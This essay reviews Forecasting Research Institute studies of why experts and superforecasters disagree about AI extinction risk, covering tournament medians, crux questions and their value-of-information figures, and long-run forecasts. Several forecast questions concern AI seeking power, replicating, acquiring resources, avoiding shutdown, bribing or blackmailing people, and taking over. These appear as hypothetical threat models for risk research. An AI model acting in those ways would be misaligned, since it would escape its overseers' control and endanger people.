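The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is about eight times as high. Dividing the extinction estimate by the catastrophe estimate gives the chance that an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These percentages are only approximate, because the medians for the two questions may belong to different people. Still, they suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction.

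That is a little surprising given what the teams argued about. Several of the arguments Hadshar collected concern only the last step. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI could use bioweapons, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and might need to succeed only once. Teams also argued about whether AI would have any motive to harm people, whether people would give it control of critical systems, and whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. The scaling view came up in the debate about timing, as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

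The groups also differed on the timing of the risk. Experts placed more than a third of the century's extinction risk before 2050, while superforecasters placed about a twelfth there. The shares for catastrophe were much closer, at 42% for experts and 34% for superforecasters.

Estimates varied enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, so knowing that someone was a superforecaster told you little about their estimate. Most AI experts' estimates fell between one in a thousand and near certainty.

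Months of debate did little to bring the groups' views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, who had the most opportunity to hear the other side.

### Did they expect different things from AI?

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments while still disagreeing about extinction. This suggests that their dispute wasn't mainly about the technology. The median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Both forecasts turned out to be too late. Five years is a real difference, but it's hard to see how it could produce an eightfold difference in estimates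 of extinction risk.

The AI experts expected somewhat earlier dates for several capabilities and gave higher probabilities to very fast economic growth in the longer run. The group averages therefore fit the bundled picture, in which earlier dates, more growth and more danger go together. But within the expert group, the people most and least concerned about AI made similar near-term forecasts. This is evidence against the idea that worry about AI comes mainly from expecting faster progress over the next few years.

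Near-term accuracy doesn't show which group to trust either. The two groups performed about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Forecasts of computing costs and spending had a clearer connection with AI timelines. FRI put the superforecasters' median answers into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when it will become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. With these answers, the model's median date was about 2090. Cotra's own median was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. Most of the difference came from assumptions about how quickly computing gets cheaper and how quickly spending on the largest training runs grows. Changing one's views on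 these two measurable trends could therefore move a timeline by decades.

But those trends don't account for all of the superforecasters' doubt. With their inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance of arriving by then. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an affordable training run might not work and the survey used a demanding definition, under which world output in some year must exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters also may not have accepted Cotra's assumptions about how much computing transformative AI requires. Even so, a roughly tenfold difference suggests that many of them doubted something other than the hardware and spending trends.

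The superforecasters' timelines, like the AI researchers', depended heavily on how advanced AI was defined. Superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060 under one definition, but in the later survey they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

### What happens when everyone assumes AGI

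The same survey asked for conditional forecasts. If the groups differed only about whether AGI would arrive, assuming its arrival should bring their risk estimates close together. The table gives the medians of the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who replied. The first row shows these respondents' tournament forecasts, which differ slightly from those of the full groups.

| Assumption and deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
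|---|---|---|
| No assumption, AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Output jump by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Output jump by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% |

Most of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters remains when both groups assume AGI by 2070. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' falls from about nine to six, but the gap grows from just under 2 percentage points to 5 because both groups raise their estimates.

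Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of AI extinction risk when they assume AGI. I would be more cautious, because the wording of the question also changed. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, but the survey question was about human extinction, without specifying a cause.

With no assumption about AGI, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%. For experts of all kinds it was 6%, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. Each group gave the same figure when it assumed AGI. The assumption may have raised their estimates of the danger from AI, or respondents may have been answering a broader question.

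The gap is sixfold whichever explanation is right. But it may not be purely about how dangerous AGI would be, because "by 2070" leaves the date open. An expert might picture AGI in 2035 and a superforecaster in 2065, with much less time left before 2100. The answers for 2200 are consistent with this. Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' estimate but raises the experts' only from 6% to 7%. Superforecasters apparently thought that much of the danger would come long after AGI arrived, or that AGI would arrive late in the period.

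Experts were less worried about a jump in output than about AGI (3% against 6% by 2100). Perhaps they thought people would still have AI under control in an economy growing that fast. But there were only 23 respondents, so a few unusual answers could have produced the difference. If the difference is real, it is evidence against a simple cluster of beliefs in which explosive growth and catastrophe always go together.

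### A general sense of danger

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risk. Beliefs about AI progress can't easily explain this, because someone who expects scaling to produce AGI by 2035 has no obvious reason to think that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Karger suggested that the correlation might reflect how fragile people think the world is, or how well they expect governments to respond to threats.

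The group medians fit that suggestion well. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For extinction from AI, the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups thus rated extinction from AI roughly five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, and they differed mainly in how high their estimates were overall.

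Experts and superforecasters also had similar priorities. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. But when FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on any of these risks, superforecasters ranked nuclear risk first and AI second in their answers after the tournament.

Even if specialists exaggerate the dangers they study, that can't fully explain the correlation. It would also raise the expert medians in both fields, but it wouldn't make the same person give high estimates across several fields.

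Part of the correlation could come from people avoiding extreme numbers, such as 0.0001%. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when FRI asked for percentages, but 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Superforecasters would probably shift less because they have more practice with probabilities, but FRI didn't run the experiment on them.

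The risks also overlap, since participants named bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI could kill people. Someone who fears AI therefore has some reason to fear those weapons more. To separate an AI worldview from general pessimism, researchers could test whether, among people who gave the same nuclear and biological estimates, those who expected AGI sooner still gave higher estimates of AI risk. FRI has published the data needed for this test.

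### Had participants engaged enough?

Rosenberg and colleagues recount the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation for the lack of agreement. He suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that even some "AI experts" might have worked on something like robot arms. He also thought that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough for even a smart person to absorb the subject.

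Several participants' accounts support him. One recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been working for months and nobody had to post in the forum. A second thought the slow comment threads were unsuited to such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls instead. Another said only about a third of their team took part in discussion. A biology expert admitted going along with everyone else's forecasts on AI. Such copying is a problem for studying clusters as well as for persuasion, because a copied forecast isn't evidence of how that person's own beliefs fit together.

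Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% versus 19%). The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject or unusually open to strange ideas.

The objection applies better to the superforecasters than to the experts. In the year before the tournament, 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. But people who were worried about AI may also have been poorly informed. One participant who found the AI debate shallow blamed the concerned side, saying most of them had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their arguments.

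The most active participants did not move toward each other, which suggests that lack of engagement wasn't the only reason the disagreement persisted. This is only moderate evidence, since someone can post a lot without understanding an opponent. The tournament couldn't resolve the question because it spread participants' attention over dozens of topics and never checked whether they could explain the other side's case. FRI therefore devoted its 2023 adversarial collaboration to AI alone.

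## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: could near-term events settle the dispute?

In FRI's 2023 study, 22 people spent eight weeks arguing about AI risk and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case fairly well, but their risk estimates were almost as far apart as before. FRI calculated that the answer to the best shared question from the study would close only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

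### Two groups of eleven

Rosenberg and colleagues drew the eleven skeptics from the 2022 tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to give estimates above 10%. However, three concerned participants started at 10% or lower, and two skeptics started above 1%.

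The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or yearly world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
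| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap remains when the question includes catastrophes that leave survivors. When FRI asked for the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' median was 1%.

FRI tried to address criticisms of the tournament, including the suspicion that skeptics had not engaged. Skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays on AI, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

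### Why some forecasts moved

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six cited that response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another lowered their estimate after learning that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* was less deadly for other human species than they had thought.

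One participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after the discussions made futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone seem more likely. FRI's definition of existential catastrophe excludes such a takeover, so the lower forecast offers little reassurance. Ryan Greenblatt made a related objection in a comment on the summary by Jhrosenberg and colleagues. Greenblatt thinks extinction may be five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and that the focus on extinction may be misleading.

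Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. The group's median estimate rose slightly, while its average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. One skeptic doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher.

Another skeptic saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, and concluded that the forecast must already be too low. This reasoning is sound because a consistent forecast must equal the average of the forecasts you expect to hold later. The same rule limits how far any near-term question can be expected to settle the dispute.

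### Did each side understand the other?

At the end of the project, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants gave the same three points when describing the skeptics' case. Both groups included rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and incentives for AI developers to be careless among the arguments for worry.

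As Rosenberg and colleagues group the answers, the concerned participants left out two of the skeptics' points when they described the skeptics' case: that there is little evidence AIs would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they themselves judged how similar the lists were, whereas a stricter test would have had outsiders guess which side wrote each summary. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood their arguments, and three concerned participants and one skeptic were dissatisfied with the other side. Still, people who can list their opponents' main arguments after dozens of hours have clearly encountered them, which is a good answer to Scott Alexander's suspicion that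 many doubters never had.

### How FRI measured a crux

FRI and the participants proposed about 250 cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. All but one concerned events by 2030. Participants gave the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. FRI then used these answers and each participant's overall forecast to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

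The first measure, value of information (VOI), is how much someone expects an answer to change their own forecast. If U is existential catastrophe by 2100 and C is the event in the crux question:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new forecast p is from an old forecast q. For a yes-or-no question it is:

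KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. VOI is highest for a question whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and FRI reports each question's VOI as a share of that maximum. The maximum is much lower for skeptics because they are already nearly sure the catastrophe won't happen, so they have little left to learn.

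Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, one for each side. The bottom five rows below follow from the formula.

| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| KL if it happens | 0.0536 | 0.0076 |
| KL if it doesn't | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.244 | 0.024 |
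| Share of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

For the concerned person, VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. The event would be good news for this person and bad news for the skeptic. The skeptic's VOI is less than a fifth as large, but it is a bigger share of the most a skeptic could learn.

These examples represent typical participants' best questions. When FRI took each person's most informative question, the median share of the maximum was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. Most participants would therefore keep at least 90% of their uncertainty, on average, even after learning the answer to the question that was most informative for them.

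Value of discrimination (VOD) measures whether an answer would bring two people closer. FRI defines the disagreement D between two forecasts as KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), and then calculates:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if it doesn't]

The two people usually give the event different probabilities, so FRI calculates P(C) from the geometric mean of their odds. A crux expected to shrink the disagreement has a positive VOD and is called convergent, while one expected to widen it has a negative VOD and is called divergent.

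Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a strong convergent crux with two imaginary people. Alice is 99% sure AGI is coming and puts the risk of doom at 60%. Bob thinks AGI is 1% likely and puts the risk at 1%, but he would agree with Alice's 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement is 1.28 now. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't, so if we take 50% as a compromise probability of AGI, it should shrink by about two-fifths on average. If the real dispute were entirely about timelines, it would look something like this.

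### What would change each side's mind

This table shows the highest-ranked cruxes for each group. The numbers are medians and may come from different people, so those within a row aren't always consistent with each other. FRI ranked the questions by VOI rather than by the shares in the last column, so those shares are out of order.

| Group | Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum VOI |
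|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Skeptics | Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely to exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| Skeptics | An AI heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
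| Skeptics | Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| Skeptics | An AI safety body exists that includes the US and China | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Concerned | Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| Concerned | Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.04% |
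| Concerned | An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.35% |
| Concerned | Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.51% |

For both groups, the top question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated this as a sign of what else would have happened by 2030, reasoning that if careful people they respected became worried, those people would probably have seen something worrying. The top cruxes are therefore less useful than they look, because they don't identify the event that would change those people's minds.

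Participants largely trusted only their own group's judgment. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said that those researchers changing their minds wouldn't move them at all. The concerned group was a little more open to superforecasters. For its median member, superforecasters changing their minds had 0.43% of the maximum value. Participants therefore also clustered by whose judgment they counted as evidence, which a list of their beliefs about AI would miss.

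The other top questions follow from each side's reasons. Skeptics doubted that anything could kill everyone and that AIs would seek power by default, so they wanted to see lethal technology or an AI that had misbehaved. Concerned participants already found the theoretical argument for danger convincing, so a theoretical solution would greatly reassure them. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance, but it wouldn't have changed the median skeptic's estimate.

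Rosenberg and colleagues overstate their finding when they conclude that, apart from trust in peers, the groups' top cruxes don't overlap. If they had ranked the questions by share of the maximum, the evaluator question would have come second for skeptics, at 0.90%. Many of the rankings are also fragile, because each group had only eleven people. When FRI resampled participants to simulate other possible groups, the alignment researchers question stayed near the top for the concerned group, but the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely noise.

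### The best shared crux

The evaluator question was also the strongest convergent crux. The question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question was the best convergent crux.

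FRI illustrates its effect with the median pair, a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Given the finding's compromise probability of 22.17%, the pair's disagreement should shrink by 5.35%. Applied to the gap in percentage points, that would be a fall from 22.7 to 21.48. FRI measured the 5.35% on the KL scale, and averaging the gaps in points directly gives about 21.7 instead. Either way, the reduction is about a twentieth, too small to make the disagreement resolvable.

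Even that modest convergence depends on whose probabilities you use. Under Blake's, the expected gap shrinks to about 20.9 points. Under Yael's, it doesn't shrink at all, because Yael's forecast has to average out to 22.9% and Blake's hardly moves. The gap would widen if the evaluator found the capabilities, so any convergence comes from the case where it doesn't find them and Yael's forecast falls a little.

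This explains why some questions would drive the groups apart. Skeptics' forecasts barely move in percentage points, so a pair converges when the skeptic expects better news than the concerned participant, and diverges when the reverse is true. The strongest divergent crux was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates of AI risk. In the median pair, the concerned participant gave this reassuring event a 20% chance and the skeptic gave it 1%. The compromise probability is therefore low, so the researchers will most likely stay worried and the concerned participant will become more worried. FRI expects that pair's gap to grow from 30 points to about 33.

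Pairs also varied a lot. Some concerned participants thought the evaluator's finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would show that testing works, since someone had caught the problem in time. In one pair, the skeptic gave the finding a 1% chance and the concerned participant gave it 55%, and learning the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement. In some other pairs, FRI expects the answer to make no difference or to increase the disagreement.

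### Why growth and capability milestones ranked low

The groups disagreed about the near future, sometimes sharply. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, while the median skeptic gave 10%. But learning the answer wouldn't have changed either median participant's risk estimate, so this difference can't explain their disagreement about 2100.

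US economic growth averaging 4% or more from 2023 to 2030 was equally uninformative. Several participants thought such growth wouldn't be surprising, given the boom of the late 1990s. Its implications for risk were also unclear, since strong growth from AI could mean that people can control AI well enough to profit from it, or that AI is becoming powerful enough to be dangerous.

The groups had similar expectations for several capability milestones. Skeptics gave a slightly higher probability than concerned participants to an AI reliably writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 (70% against 65%). They also gave a higher probability to AI solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems (20% against 10%), but such a solution would have raised the median skeptic's risk estimate only from 0.10% to 0.12%. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple cluster of beliefs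 in which people doubt the danger because they doubt the technology.

Wording accounts for some of the low scores. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, yet a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it had no value for the median participant in either group. One participant thought such papers would be easy to produce, and another thought everything depended on who judged them. A better question on the same subject could have ranked much higher.

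### Could a surprise still settle it?

Some events would change skeptics' minds substantially. If an evaluator found the dangerous capabilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the estimate would rise to 1.3%. Expected movement is still low because skeptics gave these events chances of only 1% and 0.25%. To be consistent, someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a higher chance would imply a starting estimate above 0.1%.

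The study therefore measured what participants expected to learn rather than what they could learn. Even so, a skeptic who moved from 0.1% to 1% would be far below a concerned participant at 25%. The ratio between their forecasts would shrink from 250 to 25, but the gap would narrow only from 24.9 to 24 percentage points.

Jhrosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who disagree strongly probably have no single decisive question, because if they did, they would already disagree less. That argument fails when they differ widely on how likely the event is, as Alice and Bob do. The collaboration could have found a question like theirs about the years before 2030 but didn't, though better questions may exist.

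Another difficulty is that each side can read the same question differently. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture an AI defying a government, while a doubter may picture a trivial case that technically counts. Their answers then look like a disagreement about how to respond to one event, when they had two different events in mind. The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes the more general point that people who disagree often see the world differently to begin with.

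Participants' predictions of how their own forecasts would change were also unreliable. In ten-minute answers, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters would raise their risk estimate to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, below where the group had started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments and the public were reacting.

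Finally, FRI asked about each event separately, so the 5% for the best crux doesn't show how people would respond to several events together. Someone unmoved by one warning sign might be alarmed by four. We also can't add up the effects of several cruxes, because the events are related. For instance, an AI that can replicate itself is probably also good at writing AI software.

### What the AI Conditional Trees study added

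A second FRI project, which overlapped with the collaboration, did ask about combinations. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about signs that would change their estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100. A conditional tree is a branching diagram in which each event raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions and filtered them by asking for one-minute forecasts. Eight superforecasters and eleven experts then considered the best questions more carefully.

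By the superforecasters' ratings, the method's interview questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction risk as the most popular AI questions on two ordinary forecasting sites (p = 0.025). The popular questions were easy to improve on, because they weren't written to predict extinction.

For 2030, the question with the highest VOI in both groups was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like voting, their own money or the internet. It reached 3.6% of the maximum VOI for superforecasters and 1.3% for experts. The superforecasters' figure depends heavily on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10%. This scenario therefore accounted for half of that person's total risk estimate.

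Superforecasters again tended to value questions about concrete harm, while experts cared more about alignment and advanced capabilities. This only weakly confirms the collaboration's result, because the eight superforecasters had all taken part in the collaboration, the experts came from its list of candidates, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. Economic questions generally did poorly, but superforecasters gave second place among the 2030 questions to whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years. An economic measure tied closely to AI may be more informative than national growth.

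In McCaslin and colleagues' interviews, experts with shorter timelines were generally more worried. The team had hoped to interview people with every combination of short or long timelines and high or low risk estimates, but they recruited through referrals and ended up mostly with people who combined short timelines and high risk estimates. They didn't ask for dates directly, though, and referrals tend to reach like-minded people.

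Another forecasting question in the same study suggests the opposite. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 53% that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and experts gave 60%. Yet the superforecasters' average risk estimate was 0.25%, compared with 17% for the experts. Superforecasters said that reaching parity before 2040 would leave their risk estimate about the same, while experts said it would multiply theirs by 1.4. Only four experts answered, so their figures are rough, but these superforecasters evidently didn't think a fairly early date implied much danger.

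McCaslin and colleagues then asked seven of the superforecasters to estimate risk under all 16 combinations of four events happening or not: AI shutting people out of normal life, experts judging that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible, developers shutting down a power-seeking AI, and AI killing more than a million people without an effective response. The first two had a 2030 deadline and the others 2050. The group's average risk estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Several events together could therefore move these skeptics much further than the single questions in the collaboration suggested.

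The average started at 0.94%, so all four events together would raise it to about 10%. One superforecaster had meanwhile gone from 1% to 4.2%, and that person's answers strongly affect the average in so small a group. Ten percent is still below the experts' average without any warning signs. McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask the experts about combinations of events, which would presumably raise their estimates too, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain.

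## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: long-run expectations and worldviews

Events before 2030 explain little of the dispute, so what each side expects later might explain it. At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed both groups about long-run outcomes. The median skeptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%, so the dispute doesn't stem from skeptics doubting that anyone will build it this century.

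### Both sides expected powerful AI

FRI defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. If a catastrophe requires such AI, we can calculate each group's estimate of the risk given its arrival by dividing the group's final risk estimate by its probability that such AI arrives. The result is about 0.13% for the skeptics (0.12% ÷ 0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20% ÷ 0.88). The concerned group's estimate is roughly 170 times the skeptics' both before and after this adjustment.

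The division is only approximate, because the medians for the two questions may belong to different people. A looser calculation avoids this problem. At least half of the skeptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance or more of arriving by 2100, and no skeptic ended the project with a risk estimate above 2%, so for that half the risk if it arrives is at most about 2.2%. At least half of the concerned participants put the overall risk at 20% or more, and the risk if powerful AI arrives must be at least as high as that. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive by 2100 therefore can't explain most of the gap between the groups.

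Skeptics gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist but not be in wide use by 2100, because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. Subtracting these figures leaves a chance of powerful AI in wide use of roughly 70% for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned group. The difference is still far too small to explain the gap.

### Displacement in 2045 or 2450

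The two groups did disagree widely about the timing of a later milestone. FRI asked when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as large an advantage over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "Never".

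Rosenberg and colleagues analysed the skeptics' written reasons and called three skeptics to find out how the group could expect powerful AI by 2100 but displacement centuries later. Some skeptics thought the last few percent of tasks would be important and would need humans for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills people find easy are often harder to automate than abstract reasoning. Two expected limited gains from training on text, and said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.

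Concerned participants thought the two milestones would come much closer together. They expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, and they thought the second milestone didn't depend on robots, since an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

Slow progress in robotics could explain a delay of decades, but it less easily explains one of more than three centuries. Part of the explanation is probably that some skeptics thought AI might remain a tool, stay under human control or gradually merge with humanity. Someone who expects one of these outcomes could answer 2450 or "Never" without expecting slow technical progress.

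The question's wording was also ambiguous. In a comment on the summary by Jhrosenberg and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt asked whether displacement included people choosing to follow AI advisers that served their interests, or slowly turning themselves into AIs. Rosenberg agreed that the question was highly imperfect and ambiguous about mergers, but thought such a large gap still showed that the groups expected very different futures. That seems right, although 405 years is only a rough figure. The skeptics' date is the median of eleven answers, and it could have moved a long way if a few of them had read the question differently.

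Disagreement about the date of displacement could explain a substantial part of the dispute over risk, but probably not all of it. As a rough calculation, suppose each group gave displacement a constant yearly chance from 2023, set to match its median date. The concerned group would then give displacement a 91% chance by 2100, and the skeptics would give it 12%. That would account for a factor of about eight in the gap between their risk estimates, leaving a factor of about twenty from their different views of how dangerous displacement would be. Timing would explain more if skeptics thought displacement was especially unlikely in the early decades.

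Participants distinguished displacement from catastrophe. The median concerned participant thought displacement would probably happen by 2045, but put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at only 20%. Some participants said that displacement wouldn't necessarily be bad.

### Explosive growth

The groups also disagreed sharply about whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics (11.2%) was below the lowest among the concerned participants (15%). Across all 22 people, the correlation between this forecast and the risk estimate was 0.72.

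This correlation may not reflect a belief cluster, because it could come entirely from the difference between two groups that FRI recruited for their opposing views on risk. Participants' reasons are more informative, because they disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Within the concerned group, five thought it would raise the risk and six thought it would lower it.

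The forecasts of two concerned participants, aliased Vincent and Stella, show how far apart these readings were. Vincent gave explosive growth a 35% chance. He put the risk of catastrophe at 60% with such growth and 14% without it, reasoning that economically useful AI and dangerous AI probably have a lot in common. Stella gave explosive growth a 52% chance, and put the risk at 1% with it and 20% without it. FRI's question excluded output from AI outside human control, so Stella took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable systems.

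In this study, participants who forecast high growth also tended to forecast high risk, even though many of the worried participants would have found the growth reassuring. They can't have been worried simply because they expected growth. More likely, both forecasts depend on how powerful people expect AI to become in the next few decades.

### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

The groups disagreed less when FRI asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. These harms were human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10, whether caused by AI itself or by people misusing it.

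| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the last row from 100% to get a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, because medians for different questions don't have to be consistent. With either figure for the skeptics, the groups are much closer than on existential catastrophe by 2100.

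This comparison changes both the outcomes and the period. Most of the fall in the ratio between the groups' forecasts comes from including less extreme harms, but the gap in percentage points narrows only when the period is extended. With the deadline kept at 2100, including those harms cuts the ratio from about 170 to less than 5 but widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 27. Extending the deadline to 3023 then cuts the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points.

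The similar totals also hide different fears. The next table shows median forecasts for some of the separate outcomes by 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI greatly reduces well-being | 2% | 4% |

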